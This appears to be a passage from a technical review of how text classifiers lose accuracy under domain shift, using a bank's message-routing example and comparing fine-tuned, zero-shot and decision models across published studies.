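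*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) compared ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base with training the head first (linear probing) and then fine-tuning. Training the head first changed the encoder's vectors less and gave higher accuracy, including when the model was trained on Amazon reviews and tested on other sentiment datasets. The paper attributes part of the effect to the size of the head's weights. On a small entailment dataset, their overall size was 24.8 after probing, compared with 0.96 after ordinary fine-tuning. When the head's weights are large, a small change in the encoder's vector can change the answer, so training changes the encoder less.

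Protecting the encoder doesn't stop a model from learning a bad cue, though. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), training the head first only slightly changed how BERT models handled HANS pairs with overlapping words, as expected, since the head learns from the same examples. Utama and colleagues got a larger effect by penalising every weight for moving away from its pretrained value. This raised the HANS score from 54.8 to 60.2 and lowered the score on ordinary pairs by less than two points. It also raised the PAWS score from 29.6 to 37.1, still far below the zero-shot score of 51.8.

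### What label names add, and when they mislead

A zero-shot classifier never trains on the bank's messages, so it can't learn from them that "app" means technical. In the example with two cues, it might rely on the fault cue and get 80% right in both domains. The trained classifier would get 95% right on banking messages but only 40% on insurance messages. If the bank compared the two only before the purchase, it would choose the trained classifier, which would be less accurate afterwards.

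Pretraining also teaches accidental associations, so a zero-shot model can still lose accuracy when the domain changes, though its weaknesses don't come from the bank's 24 examples.

Keeping the label words during training preserves little of this advantage. With 512 examples per label, Utama and colleagues' blank-filling model scored 54.8 on HANS and 29.6 on PAWS, while a model with a new head scored 52.6 and 26.8. It seems that the label words give the model a better starting point but don't stop training from moving it away.

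Label names lose their advantage when a label's meaning changes, as when the bank files payouts under "billing" and the insurer files them under "account". If 30% of messages at both companies are about payouts, and customers word them identically, a zero-shot model that takes the names literally and a model trained on the bank's examples will both misfile 30% of the insurer's messages.

The texts are the same in this case, so the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is zero and only *λ* reflects the problem. Any classifier that sees only the message must be wrong about each payout at one company or the other, so its two error rates add up to at least 0.30. Comparing unlabelled texts can't reveal this, but a few labelled insurance messages can.

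Public datasets also define the same label differently. In the review data that Ben-David and colleagues used, "negative" means one or two stars, and they discarded three-star reviews. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, also used Amazon reviews but counted three stars as negative. A model trained on the first collection could easily misclassify three-star reviews in the second.

### Measuring the distance between domains

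If the meanings of the labels stay the same, the bank can at least measure how far apart the texts are. The simplest method compares vocabulary. Aarab used weighted Jaccard similarity to compare all 22 datasets in BTZSC. If *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of word *i* in the two domains, then

*J* = Σᵢ min(*pᵢ*, *qᵢ*) / Σᵢ max(*pᵢ*, *qᵢ*)

Suppose only three words matter. "Payment", "card" and "claim" have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% at the bank, and 30%, 0% and 70% at the insurer. Adding up the smaller share for each word gives 0.5, and adding up the larger gives 1.5, so the similarity is 0.5 divided by 1.5, or 0.33. Datasets with identical word shares score 1, and those with no words in common score 0. Aarab found little overlap between datasets for different kinds of task and more between datasets from the same source, such as Wikipedia.

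Another method trains a classifier to tell the domains apart. *DAdEE* (2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers split the unlabelled texts from both domains into halves, train a linear classifier on one half to recognise which domain a text comes from, and measure its error *e* on the other half. The proxy A-distance is

*d* = 2(1 − 2*e*)

If the classifier can only guess, *e* is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the distance is 1.6, and if it is never wrong, the distance is 2. Messages about premiums and car accidents are easy to distinguish from messages about bank cards, so the bank should expect a distance near 2. A large distance alone doesn't mean that the bank's classifier will fail, because the words that separate the domains may have nothing to do with choosing a queue.

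Predicting the loss of accuracy from a distance requires knowing how the two were related in other domains. Elsahar and Gallé collected reviews from 23 domains, which gave 506 pairs of source and target. For each model, they fitted a straight line relating distance to loss of accuracy on some domains, then used it to predict the loss on another. The table gives the prediction errors in percentage points of accuracy.

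| Prediction from | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| The average loss in other domains | 5.2 | 12.8 |
| Proxy A-distance on the texts | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| Proxy A-distance on the model's internal vectors | 2.2 | 4.6 |

Using the distance cut the average error by at least half. The version based on internal vectors did best, probably because a sentiment model's vectors leave out some differences irrelevant to sentiment. However, the experiments used older recurrent networks, and every domain consisted of reviews.

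Elsahar and Gallé also made the method fail by putting one tag at the start of every source text and another at the start of every target text. The tags have no bearing on sentiment, but they make the domains very easy to tell apart. With the tags added, the proxy A-distance on the texts predicted losses no better than the average did, and the version on internal vectors did slightly worse. An email footer with the insurer's name could have the same effect, so the bank should remove such text before measuring anything.

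In later tests, some measures of the difference between domains tracked the loss of accuracy much better than others. *Domain Divergences* (Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 measures using DistilBERT, a small encoder. On sentiment, the best measures compared word frequencies. Two of them, Rényi and Jensen–Shannon divergence, had correlations of about 0.71 with the loss of accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The correlation was 0.54 for proxy A-distance and about zero for the cosine distance between the encoder's vectors. For vocabulary overlap it was −0.57, which is negative because more overlap goes with a smaller loss. A correlation of 0.71 accounts for only half the variation in losses, and these figures come from only five kinds of review.

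*Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Text Classification via DistanceNet-Bandits* (2020) likewise reports that most distance measures correlated with accuracy across domains. CORAL, which compares how the features vary together, had the weakest correlation. It was also among the weakest measures on sentiment in tests by Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues.

*UDALM* (2021) trained BERT in four ways and averaged the results over twelve pairs of domains. The method with the lowest target error barely reduced the proxy A-distance, and the study found no correlation between distance and accuracy. So making two domains look alike inside a model doesn't necessarily make the model more accurate, even if distance helps to predict which new domains will be difficult. The study is sometimes used as evidence against that kind of prediction, which is a separate question.

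The bank has labels from only one domain, so it can't fit a line. Elsahar and Gallé needed about three other labelled domains before their predictions became acceptable. Labelling 100 insurance messages would be less work, and if the classifier got around 80% of them right, the bank would know the classifier's accuracy to within about eight percentage points.

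## Measured losses when inputs leave the domain of the examples

The bank's classifier will probably lose accuracy on the insurer's messages, but the loss could be anywhere from two to thirty points. Researchers measure such losses by training a classifier on one collection of texts and testing it on another. Published results cover that range, partly because some domains differ more than others and partly because researchers calculate the loss in different ways.

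### Early experiments

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, collected Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with 2,000 labelled reviews per category. A linear classifier trained on book reviews got 80.4% of other book reviews right, while one trained on electronics reviews got 70.7% of book reviews right. The loss was smaller between electronics and kitchen appliances. On electronics reviews, a classifier trained on kitchen appliance reviews scored 82.7%, compared with 84.4% for one trained on electronics reviews, presumably because people praise a toaster and a radio in similar words.

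Pretrained models reduced these losses but did not eliminate them. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that models such as BERT lost less accuracy than bag-of-words classifiers and older neural networks, though larger models did not reliably lose less than smaller ones. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested DistilBERT on star ratings by Amazon reviewers absent from its training data. Average accuracy fell only from about 75% to 72%, but accuracy for the new reviewer at the 10th percentile was about 54%, so a small average loss can hide a large one for some reviewers.

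*GLUE-X* (2023) tested 21 pretrained models on 13 out-of-domain datasets and found that performance fell throughout. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023) that many earlier target datasets were too similar to the source to be a serious test. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks with 20 datasets chosen to differ more from one another.

### Separating the shift from a harder target

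Suppose the bank's classifier gets 90% of banking messages right and 75% of insurance messages, a drop of 15 points. Insurance messages may be harder to sort, because customers describe accidents at length and make the request hard to find. If a classifier trained on insurance messages would get 80% of them right, then 5 points of the drop come from training on the wrong domain, and the other 10 come from the difficulty of the messages.

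Let *A*(*s*→*t*) be the accuracy on domain *t* of a classifier trained on domain *s*. Then

*A*(*s*→*s*) − *A*(*s*→*t*) = [*A*(*t*→*t*) − *A*(*s*→*t*)] + [*A*(*s*→*s*) − *A*(*t*→*t*)]

The left side is the drop that most studies report. The first bracket on the right is the loss from training on the source instead of the target, and the second is the difference in difficulty between the two domains. Calculating them separately requires labelled training data from both domains, which many studies don't have.

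The distinction can reverse a conclusion. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained four standard classifiers to recognise machine-written text from 30 measurements of each document, such as its number of paragraphs and the variety of its vocabulary. The classifiers are not language models, but the arithmetic is the same. The researchers used two collections from 2025 competitions. PAN consists of essays, news and fiction, and COLING has a wider mix that includes Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers.

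XGBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees, scored an F1 of 96.94 when trained and tested on PAN, but 67.23 when tested on COLING. When trained on COLING, it showed no drop, scoring 78.53 on COLING and 78.56 on PAN. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's variety produces more robust classifiers, but they also note that COLING may just be harder. Comparing classifiers on the same test set supports the second explanation.

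| Classifier | On PAN: trained on PAN | On PAN: trained on COLING | Loss | On COLING: trained on COLING | On COLING: trained on PAN | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 78.5 | 67.2 | 11.3 |
| Random forest | 95.8 | 80.0 | 15.9 | 80.3 | 74.9 | 5.4 |
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 78.1 | 19.3 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 0.2 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 82.8 | 12.6 | 75.5 | 76.5 | −1.0 |

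All four classifiers lose more when trained on COLING and applied to PAN than the other way around, although the first direction had appeared to involve no loss. Training on COLING instead of PAN would lower the score on texts like PAN's by 13 to 19 points, while training on PAN instead of COLING would lower it on texts like COLING's by 0 to 11 points.

The transfer from COLING to PAN may be even worse than it appears in the table. About 64% of the PAN test texts are machine-written, so a program that called every text machine-written would have an F1 of about 78.4 for that class. If the cross-tests used the same F1 as the main results, two of the four COLING-trained classifiers did not do meaningfully better than that.

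There is also reason to doubt the size of the losses in both directions. One of the 30 measurements is the entropy of a text's parts of speech, which averages 2.3 for human texts on PAN and 12.0 on COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would require about 4,000 equally common parts of speech, so the program probably calculated it differently for the two collections. If so, a classifier trained on one collection would fail on the other for reasons unrelated to how people or machines write.

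### Why some sources transfer better than others

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, fine-tuned two small encoders, XLM-RoBERTa and DeBERTa, to detect machine-written text in one of four domains: scientific abstracts, news, product reviews or answers to questions. Each training set contained 1,500 human texts and 1,500 machine-written ones from a single domain. In the cross-domain tests, the same language model wrote the machine texts for both source and target, so only the kind of text changed.

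The detectors were almost perfect on their own domain, but those trained on abstracts got as little as 57% right on news, where guessing would get 50%. Detectors trained on news classified it almost perfectly, so nearly all of this loss comes from the change of domain. Detectors trained on reviews or on questions and answers did better on news than those trained on abstracts. Xia and colleagues suspected that abstracts are a poor source because they contain so many passive verbs, but none of the 80 linguistic features they measured was significantly related to cross-domain accuracy after correction for multiple testing.

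*C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, reports a similar failure. The researchers trained separate versions of a detector of machine-written text on news, law, encyclopedia articles, literature, and questions and answers. The version trained on questions and answers averaged 79.9% across the other four domains, with only 61.8% on law. Law had the highest median scores of the five domains for the benchmark's 17 ready-made detectors, so the likely cause is again the shift in domain rather than the difficulty of legal text. Someone without labelled legal texts would probably get a lower score still, because the researchers used the labelled test texts to choose the cut-off between "human" and "machine".

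The detector trained on news scored between 86.1% and 88.6% on every other domain. Yang and colleagues suggest that news varies in vocabulary and structure, so the detector learns cues that also work elsewhere, whereas a detector trained on questions and answers learns their fixed form. They make the same argument about literature, which was the hardest target (detectors trained on other domains averaged 78.2%) but apparently a good source (85.4% on average). The argument is weaker for literature because the 85.4% average leaves out literature, the hardest target, while the averages for the other four detectors include it.

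In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier that uses 284 linguistic features twice for each target domain, once on texts from that domain and once on texts from the nine other domains in their collection. Testing both versions on the same target makes it easy to separate the effect of domain shift from the difficulty of the target. The average macro F1 was 0.903 with the target's own training texts and 0.800 without them. The table gives six of the ten domains.

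| Target domain | Trained on the target | Trained on the other nine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.803 | 0.783 | −0.02 |
| SQuAD (encyclopedia passages) | 0.803 | 0.658 | −0.15 |
| XSum (news) | 0.945 | 0.910 | −0.04 |
| TLDR (news) | 0.916 | 0.713 | −0.20 |
| ROCStories (very short stories) | 0.931 | 0.698 | −0.23 |
| SciGen (scientific writing) | 0.913 | 0.925 | +0.01 |

Classifiers trained on Yelp and SQuAD are equally accurate on their own domains, but training on a different domain lowers accuracy substantially only on SQuAD. The two news collections also give quite different results. The name of a domain therefore does not reliably predict the loss, and a bank could not assume that another study's results for "customer messages" would apply to its own.

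### Accident reports across industries

Detecting machine-written text is an unusual task because the signs of machine writing can change with the subject, the author and the model. A study of accident reports is closer to the bank's situation, because the labels keep their meaning while the vocabulary changes. In *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis*, Yapi, Latouche and colleagues (2026) divided French reports into short statements and had two experts label each as part of the work situation, an unfavourable condition, the accident itself or a consequence. They trained models on 42,244 statements from the construction industry, then tested them without further training on reports from metalworking, from chemicals and plastics, and from a private industrial cleaning company.

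The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the share of statements the model classified correctly, calculated separately for each of the four labels and then averaged. The second and third rows use the same encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

| Method | Construction | Metalworking | Chemicals and plastics | Company | Average of the three targets | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.9% | 78.3% | 76.7% | 70.1% | 75.0% | 8.9 |
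| Encoder with fixed weights | 86.3% | 81.7% | 80.2% | 68.9% | 76.9% | 9.4 |
| Encoder fine-tuned throughout | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.8% | 6.1 |

Full fine-tuning scored highest both in the source domain and on the targets, and its score fell least between them. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite with images, where updating the whole network hurt accuracy in new domains. Updating only the last one to three layers gave 80.0% to 82.2% on the targets, so in this case training more of the encoder improved transfer. The task may be one reason. Descriptions of a fall from scaffolding and a burn from molten metal share almost no words, so a model that learns to label both "accident" from the range of events within construction has to rely on something more general than vocabulary. Another possible reason is the size of the training set, which is about 1,760 times the bank's 24 messages.

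The company's reports were hardest for every method, but the two experts agreed on them more often than on any other collection (93.6% of statements), so the labels were not unusually ambiguous. The reports differed from the others in form, with about two statements each instead of seven, and contained little about the work situation. Company staff also wrote them for an internal system, while all the other reports came from one national database. For the bank, the format of an insurer's web form or call-centre notes could therefore matter as much as the subject matter. Results on the company's reports were also less stable, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points over ten runs of ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 0.2 on metalworking.

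Yapi and colleagues did not train a model on any of the three targets, so their drops still include differences in difficulty.

### Hate speech and moderation

Moderation datasets often use the same label names with different definitions. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026), a classifier trained on tweets from the OLID dataset scored a macro F1 of 0.795 on OLID's test set and 0.431 on English texts from another dataset, MLMA. Changing the language as well lowered the score by a further 0.065 for French and 0.177 for Arabic, both less than the 0.364 drop from changing the dataset alone.

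The study attributes the 0.364 drop to the annotation rules. OLID's annotators concentrated on swearing and direct insults. MLMA's creators searched for words that refer to groups of people, and they counted a good deal of indirect discrimination without swearing as offensive. A classifier that has learned OLID's rules correctly will get many of those texts wrong, and more examples from OLID would not help. This explanation is plausible, but the drop also includes any difference in difficulty between the datasets.

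Companies can easily miss such losses because a dataset's own test set doesn't reveal them. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers that recognise malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. One classifier, a logistic regression on the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUROC (a measure of ranking) of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on the datasets' official test sets. When the researchers tested it on a dataset they had left out of training entirely, the score fell by more than 8 points. Across the four main models, the gap between cross-validation and this stricter test was 8.0 to 16.5 points. The official test sets came from the same sources as the training texts, so a classifier could do well on them by recognising the source.

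### Whether the best model stays the best

Fine-tuning stayed ahead in the accident study, but the ranking of models often changed in the detection studies. The most accurate model on banking messages may therefore not be the most accurate on insurance messages, so the bank may not be able to keep the model it chose before the purchase.

El Attar and colleagues compared their feature-based classifier with Longformer, a pretrained encoder for long texts. When the training data covered every domain and text generator in the test, Longformer had a macro F1 of 0.907 and the feature-based classifier had 0.832. On four new domains with text from two new generators, Longformer fell to 0.703, while the feature-based classifier fell only to 0.811.

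Longformer still had a slightly higher AUROC on the new texts, however, at 0.892 against 0.883. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the texts, while macro F1 also depends on the threshold that separates the two classes. Longformer still ranked the new texts about as well as the other model, but its threshold no longer suited them.

The same thing happened to several small encoders in a larger comparison, *Detecting the Machine*. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) fine-tuned them to recognise machine-written answers in two collections. The machine answers came from ChatGPT in HC3 and from Mistral-7B in ELI5.

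| Encoder | HC3 accuracy, trained on HC3 | ELI5 accuracy, trained on HC3 | ELI5 AUROC, trained on HC3 | ELI5 accuracy, trained on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 96.8% | 79.7% | 0.974 | 96.5% |
| DistilBERT | 95.0% | 88.4% | 0.958 | 96.9% |
| BERT | 90.4% | 84.0% | 0.949 | 93.9% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 0.876 | 77.9% |
| ELECTRA | 86.4% | 84.9% | 0.960 | 96.1% |

RoBERTa was the most accurate of the five on HC3 and the second least accurate on ELI5, yet it had the best AUROC on ELI5. It still gave machine-written answers a probability close to 1, but the average probability it gave to human answers rose from 0.06 to 0.41. At a cut-off of 0.5, it labelled about 40% of the human answers as machine-written. If the bank's classifier fails in this way, it may send far too many insurance messages to one queue while still ranking them sensibly.

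These figures are limited evidence about the effect of changing domains, for two reasons. Before the researchers matched the texts by length, 69% of HC3's questions came from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so the shift is largely a change of generator. The table also reports only one training run per encoder. DeBERTa scored only 77.9% on ELI5 when trained on ELI5, which suggests that its training went badly, so its drop to 57.3% may be weak evidence about the model.

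### Zero-shot and trained models on the same shift

A zero-shot model has no source domain, so it can't lose accuracy by leaving one. It can still be less accurate than a trained model that has lost a great deal of its accuracy. Researchers have to score both on the same target texts to find out which is more accurate after a shift.

Baidya and colleagues had generative models classify texts as human-written or machine-written. They used 500 texts from each collection and tested each model with no examples and with three or five.

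| Model | HC3, no examples | ELI5, no examples | HC3, with examples | ELI5, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 55.8% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 62.0% | 48.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 57.4% |

Llama-3.1-8B's zero-shot accuracy was low, but almost the same on both collections. RoBERTa lost 17 points from HC3 to ELI5 but was still nearly 13 points more accurate than Llama on ELI5. Of the five encoders trained on HC3, only DeBERTa did worse than Llama.

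Comparing drops in points also favours weak models, because they have less to lose. On a choice between two equally common classes, a model with 68% accuracy is guessing after losing 18 points, while a model with 97% has 47 to lose. A fairer measure is the share of its advantage over guessing that a model keeps:

share kept = (*A*(target) − chance) / (*A*(source) − chance)

RoBERTa kept 63% of its advantage, DistilBERT 85% and ELECTRA 96%. The same comparison of Llama's two zero-shot scores gives 94%, so the zero-shot model was no more stable than ELECTRA, the most stable of the trained encoders. If the bank has to sort insurance messages, it wants the model with the highest accuracy on them, not the most stable one.

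Zero-shot models are also at a particular disadvantage in this task because the label "machine-written", unlike "billing", doesn't describe what to look for in a text. The results are much closer for emotions, whose names are ordinary words. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) compares zero-shot decision models and language models with encoders fine-tuned on the target dataset's training texts. Under most ways of averaging the datasets, the three leading zero-shot systems were 0 to 2.6 points behind the fine-tuned encoders in macro F1.

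The results behind that average varied widely between collections. The three systems were 13 to 16 points ahead of the encoders on BRIGHTER and 17 to 22 points behind on GoEmotions. If an encoder leads by two points when it trains on the right domain, a drop of the size seen in the accident study would put it behind zero-shot. On a dataset like GoEmotions, it could lose 15 points and still be ahead.

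Hate-speech experiments suggest that training a model on other datasets can still beat using it zero-shot, provided there are several of them. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a collection of hate-speech datasets, then repeated the training with each test dataset left out in turn. On the omitted dataset, the trained model generally did better than the same model used zero-shot. The comparison is fair because all three conditions use the same base model. Unlike in the OLID experiment, the training data contained many definitions of hate speech, so the model couldn't do well in training by learning the habits of a single group of annotators.

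With larger models, the evidence leans towards zero-shot or in-context methods. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tested five large language models and smaller fine-tuned models on BOSS. The fine-tuned models were clearly better in the source domain when they had plenty of labels, but the large models did better in the target domains when given examples in the prompt. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), which uses models of up to 70 billion parameters to grade other models' answers, likewise recommends zero-shot use over fine-tuning on data from another domain. Neither result carries over directly to the bank, because the BOSS comparison changes both model size and method, and grading answers is a different task from sorting messages.

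### Whether training on a few examples loses more

If the bank's classifier were trained on 24 examples, it could learn a cue that matches a label only by chance, such as the word "app". A training set of 24,000 would contain exceptions to most such cues, but the classifier would also learn more about how banking customers write, so it isn't obvious which version would lose more accuracy on insurance messages.

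Utama and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test, on sentence pairs that share most of their words. They trained RoBERTa-large on 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 examples per label, with five different samples at each size, and tested every version on ordinary pairs and on pairs designed to make word overlap an unreliable cue. As the number of examples grew, accuracy on ordinary pairs rose quickly, while overall performance on the designed pairs gradually declined.

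The pattern also held on a third pair of datasets. On SNLI, which contains ordinary entailment pairs, accuracy rose from 49.7% with no examples to 88.1% with 512 per label. On the Scramble Test, which contains SNLI-style pairs with high overlap and misleading word order, the zero-shot model was more accurate, scoring 64.7% compared with 50.1% for the model given 512 examples per label.

Whether training was still worthwhile depends on the mixture of inputs. Training gained 38.4 points on ordinary pairs and lost 14.6 on scrambled ones. If *f* is the share of scrambled pairs among the texts to be classified, training does more harm than good when

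14.6 × *f* > 38.4 × (1 − *f*)

which means when *f* is above 72%. For MNLI and HANS, the same calculation gives 81%. A user whose texts were mostly ordinary should therefore still have trained the model, but a user who cared especially about the difficult pairs should not.

Later work suggests that the damage does not keep growing with the size of the training set. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) used full-size datasets and found that larger models relied much less on word overlap, and that models gradually stopped relying on it when trained for longer. Utama and colleagues had found that extra passes through a few hundred examples made little difference. Both results could hold if a full-size dataset contains enough exceptions to the overlap cue for a model to learn from them during long training, while a few hundred examples contain hardly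 any. Accuracy on difficult pairs would then fall at first as labels are added and recover later, leaving a user with a few hundred labels worst off. This is a conjecture, because no single experiment has measured accuracy across that whole range of training set sizes.

An ordinary change of domain may also lower accuracy less than pairs designed to mislead the model. In the accident study, which had a natural shift and tens of thousands of examples, fine-tuning helped on every target.

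### The comparison that is missing

There appears to be no published experiment that compares all the bank's options for small models on the same natural change of domain. Such an experiment would use one base model zero-shot, with source examples in the prompt, fine-tuned on 8 to 64 source examples per class, and fine-tuned on the full source dataset. It would test all four versions on the same target texts, along with a fifth version trained on target data, to distinguish accuracy lost through the change of domain from lower accuracy because the target texts are harder.

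Each existing study covers part of this question. Utama and colleagues varied the number of examples for a single model but used artificial targets. Baidya and colleagues compared trained encoders with prompted models, so the model changed along with the method, and they did not fine-tune on small samples. Hatanpää and colleagues compared prompts with matching and mismatched examples. The hate-speech study compared zero-shot classification with full training on one model but did not fine-tune it on a few examples.

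The gap in measurements is widest for decision models, which have existed for less than three months. Iqbal and colleagues measured how many labels a trained model needs to overtake Jev, but they took the training and test texts from the same collections. If the trained model lost ten points in a new domain and Jev lost two, a lead that took 2,500 labels to build would disappear, but if both lost ten, the lead would remain. Nobody seems to have measured which happens for topic and intent classification, the tasks closest to the bank's.

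## Zero-shot models outside the domains and tasks they were trained on

A zero-shot classifier has no banking examples to mislead it, but it can also lose accuracy because of its earlier training. Its pretraining text may have contained little about car insurance, or the second round of training, which taught it to match texts with labels, may have used material unlike the insurer's messages, labels or questions.

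### What training on decisions changes

Iqbal and colleagues isolated the effect of the second round of training by comparing a decision model, Nimble-9B, with the language model underneath it, Qwen3.5-9B. Nimble-9B is Qwen3.5-9B plus a LoRA adapter that Nimble's developers trained on 2,676 synthetic examples. Both models received the same prompts and ran at the same numerical precision, so any difference between them comes from the adapter.

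The table gives macro F1 and calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident about a group of answers and gets 70% of them right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

| Dataset | Macro F1, Qwen3.5-9B | Macro F1, Nimble-9B | Calibration error, Qwen3.5-9B | Calibration error, Nimble-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (intents) | 0.955 | 0.962 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
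| HWU64 (intents) | 0.884 | 0.896 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| TREC (question types) | 0.903 | 0.872 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 0.487 | 0.470 | 34.0 | 33.6 |
| Financial PhraseBank | 0.749 | 0.629 | 16.8 | 26.3 |

Five of the ten differences are statistically significant: both on CLINC150, both on Financial PhraseBank, and the one in calibration on HWU64. The adapter made the model's confidence more trustworthy on requests to an assistant, but on financial news it made the confidence less trustworthy and lowered macro F1 by 12 points.

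The financial task is to judge, from an investor's point of view, how a sentence is likely to affect a company's share price. Nimble recognised more positive sentences than Qwen (269 of 280, up from 246) and more negative ones (119 of 125, up from 111), but far fewer neutral ones (202 of 565, down from 364). It labelled 285 of the neutral sentences positive. The adapter seems to have shifted the boundary of the neutral class without removing much of what the model had learned about finance. The label descriptions in the prompt did not prevent this shift. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the synthetic examples may reflect a different idea of positive news from an investor's, but they could not check this without the training data.

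Nimble's developers added 500 public TREC questions to the training data for a later release, and its macro F1 on TREC rose from 0.872 to 0.963. The increase shows how much performance depends on the training data, but TREC no longer tests that release on an unfamiliar task because the model has trained on TREC questions.

### A gain that came from the prompt

Tev1-4B, a decision model built on Qwen3.5-4B, scored 10 points higher than its base model on financial news when Iqbal and colleagues gave both models prompts in the layout on which Tev1 had trained. That layout was a structured data object containing the text, the question and the options. The lead vanished when they wrote the question and options as plain text.

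| Prompt for Financial PhraseBank | Qwen3.5-4B | Tev1-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Nimble-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decision model's own layout | 63.5 | 73.5 | 74.9 | 62.9 |
| Plain text, scored by option letter | 73.1 | 71.4 | 68.9 | 62.6 |
| Plain text, scored by label name | 72.2 | 70.6 | 76.5 | 68.3 |

Nimble trails its base model in every row, so the prompt can't explain the loss, although it does affect its size. The gap is 12.0 points in Nimble's own layout, 6.3 with plain text and letters, and 8.2 with plain text and label names. A loss of 6 to 12 points on this dataset is a safer estimate of the adapter's effect than the largest figure alone. Tev1 kept one advantage over its base model in plain text, a calibration error 2.4 to 5.4 points lower.

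A model can also face more options than it was trained on. Tev1's developers trained it mostly on decisions with up to eight options, while the questions from CLINC150 and HWU64 offered 18 to 22. Tev1 still beat its base model by 2.5 and 2.8 points on these datasets, so the long lists did not make its accuracy collapse. But Iqbal and colleagues tested them only in Tev1's own layout, which had handicapped the base model on financial news. Measuring how much the extra options reduce accuracy would require giving Tev1 the same texts with short and long lists, which nobody has done. If the bank wants to sort messages into 20 categories with a model like this, it would need to run that test itself.

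### Social science texts

Social scientists label texts for qualities such as politeness, ideology and persuasion, a very different task from routing support tickets. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested Jev, open decision models and 19 general language models on 18 such tasks with 7,977 texts. Three tasks served as a pilot, and the main comparisons used the other 15.

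Jev trailed the best general model on 14 of the 15 tasks, and the median gap over all 15 was 11.6 points of macro F1. This figure overstates the gap a user would face, because Ibrahim and Zaki picked the best of 19 models separately for each task, using the test texts. Jev's median score was 0.581, close to the 0.611 of Gemma 4 31B, an open model in its price range. The best small system was SemIf-4B, the Qwen model without decision training mentioned earlier, with a median of 0.550.

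The last column of the next table contains published scores for RoBERTa-large, which other researchers had fine-tuned on each task.

| Task | SemIf-4B | Jev | Best of 19 general models | Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion in single messages | 0.550 | 0.607 | 0.724 | 0.520 |
| Politeness | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.678 | 0.758 |
| Power between speakers | 0.549 | 0.581 | 0.711 | 0.727 |
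| Emotion | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.619 | 0.716 |
| Empathy | 0.198 | 0.269 | 0.314 | 0.716 |

RoBERTa-large beat Jev on 11 of the 17 tasks for which it has a published score. On three of the other six, it scored near or below chance, so its training had probably failed. A small encoder trained on labelled examples from the right domain was therefore usually the better choice, even compared with zero-shot models released three years later.

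The Empathy texts are conversations in everyday language between people supporting one another. Jev was at least 90% confident about 78% of them but got only 38% of those right, about the same accuracy as on the whole set. Every general model failed too. RoBERTa scored 0.716, so a model can learn the pattern in the labels from examples, but apparently can't work it out from the ordinary meaning of "empathy".

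Jev's calibration error was 6.3 points in identifying features of Indian English, against a median of 15.7 on the other seven tasks about single utterances. Ibrahim and Zaki had expected its confidence to be least reliable there, since business data probably contains little of the dialect. Jev also had the highest macro F1, 0.640, although its lead over the best general model was within the margin of error. The open decision models Nimble-9B and Laya scored much lower, at 0.460 and 0.046. The task only tests whether a model can name features of the dialect, so it doesn't show whether a model would correctly sort a customer's complaint written in Indian English.

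Decision training also helped a very small model on some tasks and hurt it on others. Ibrahim and Zaki compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained on decisions, reading both models' outputs in the same way. Training raised the median macro F1 from 0.278 to 0.361. The score rose from 0.342 to 0.602 on misinformation, but fell from 0.419 to 0.333 on predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic. A score of 0.333 is what a model would get on two equally common classes by giving every text the same label.

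Two scores on the emotion dataset look too high for zero-shot models. The open decision model decider-2b, with 2 billion parameters, scored 0.810, and Von, with 0.4 billion, scored 0.766. The best general model scored 0.619. The most likely explanation is that developers trained both small models on this dataset or on a similarly labelled one. The bank should not expect similar scores on its own categories.

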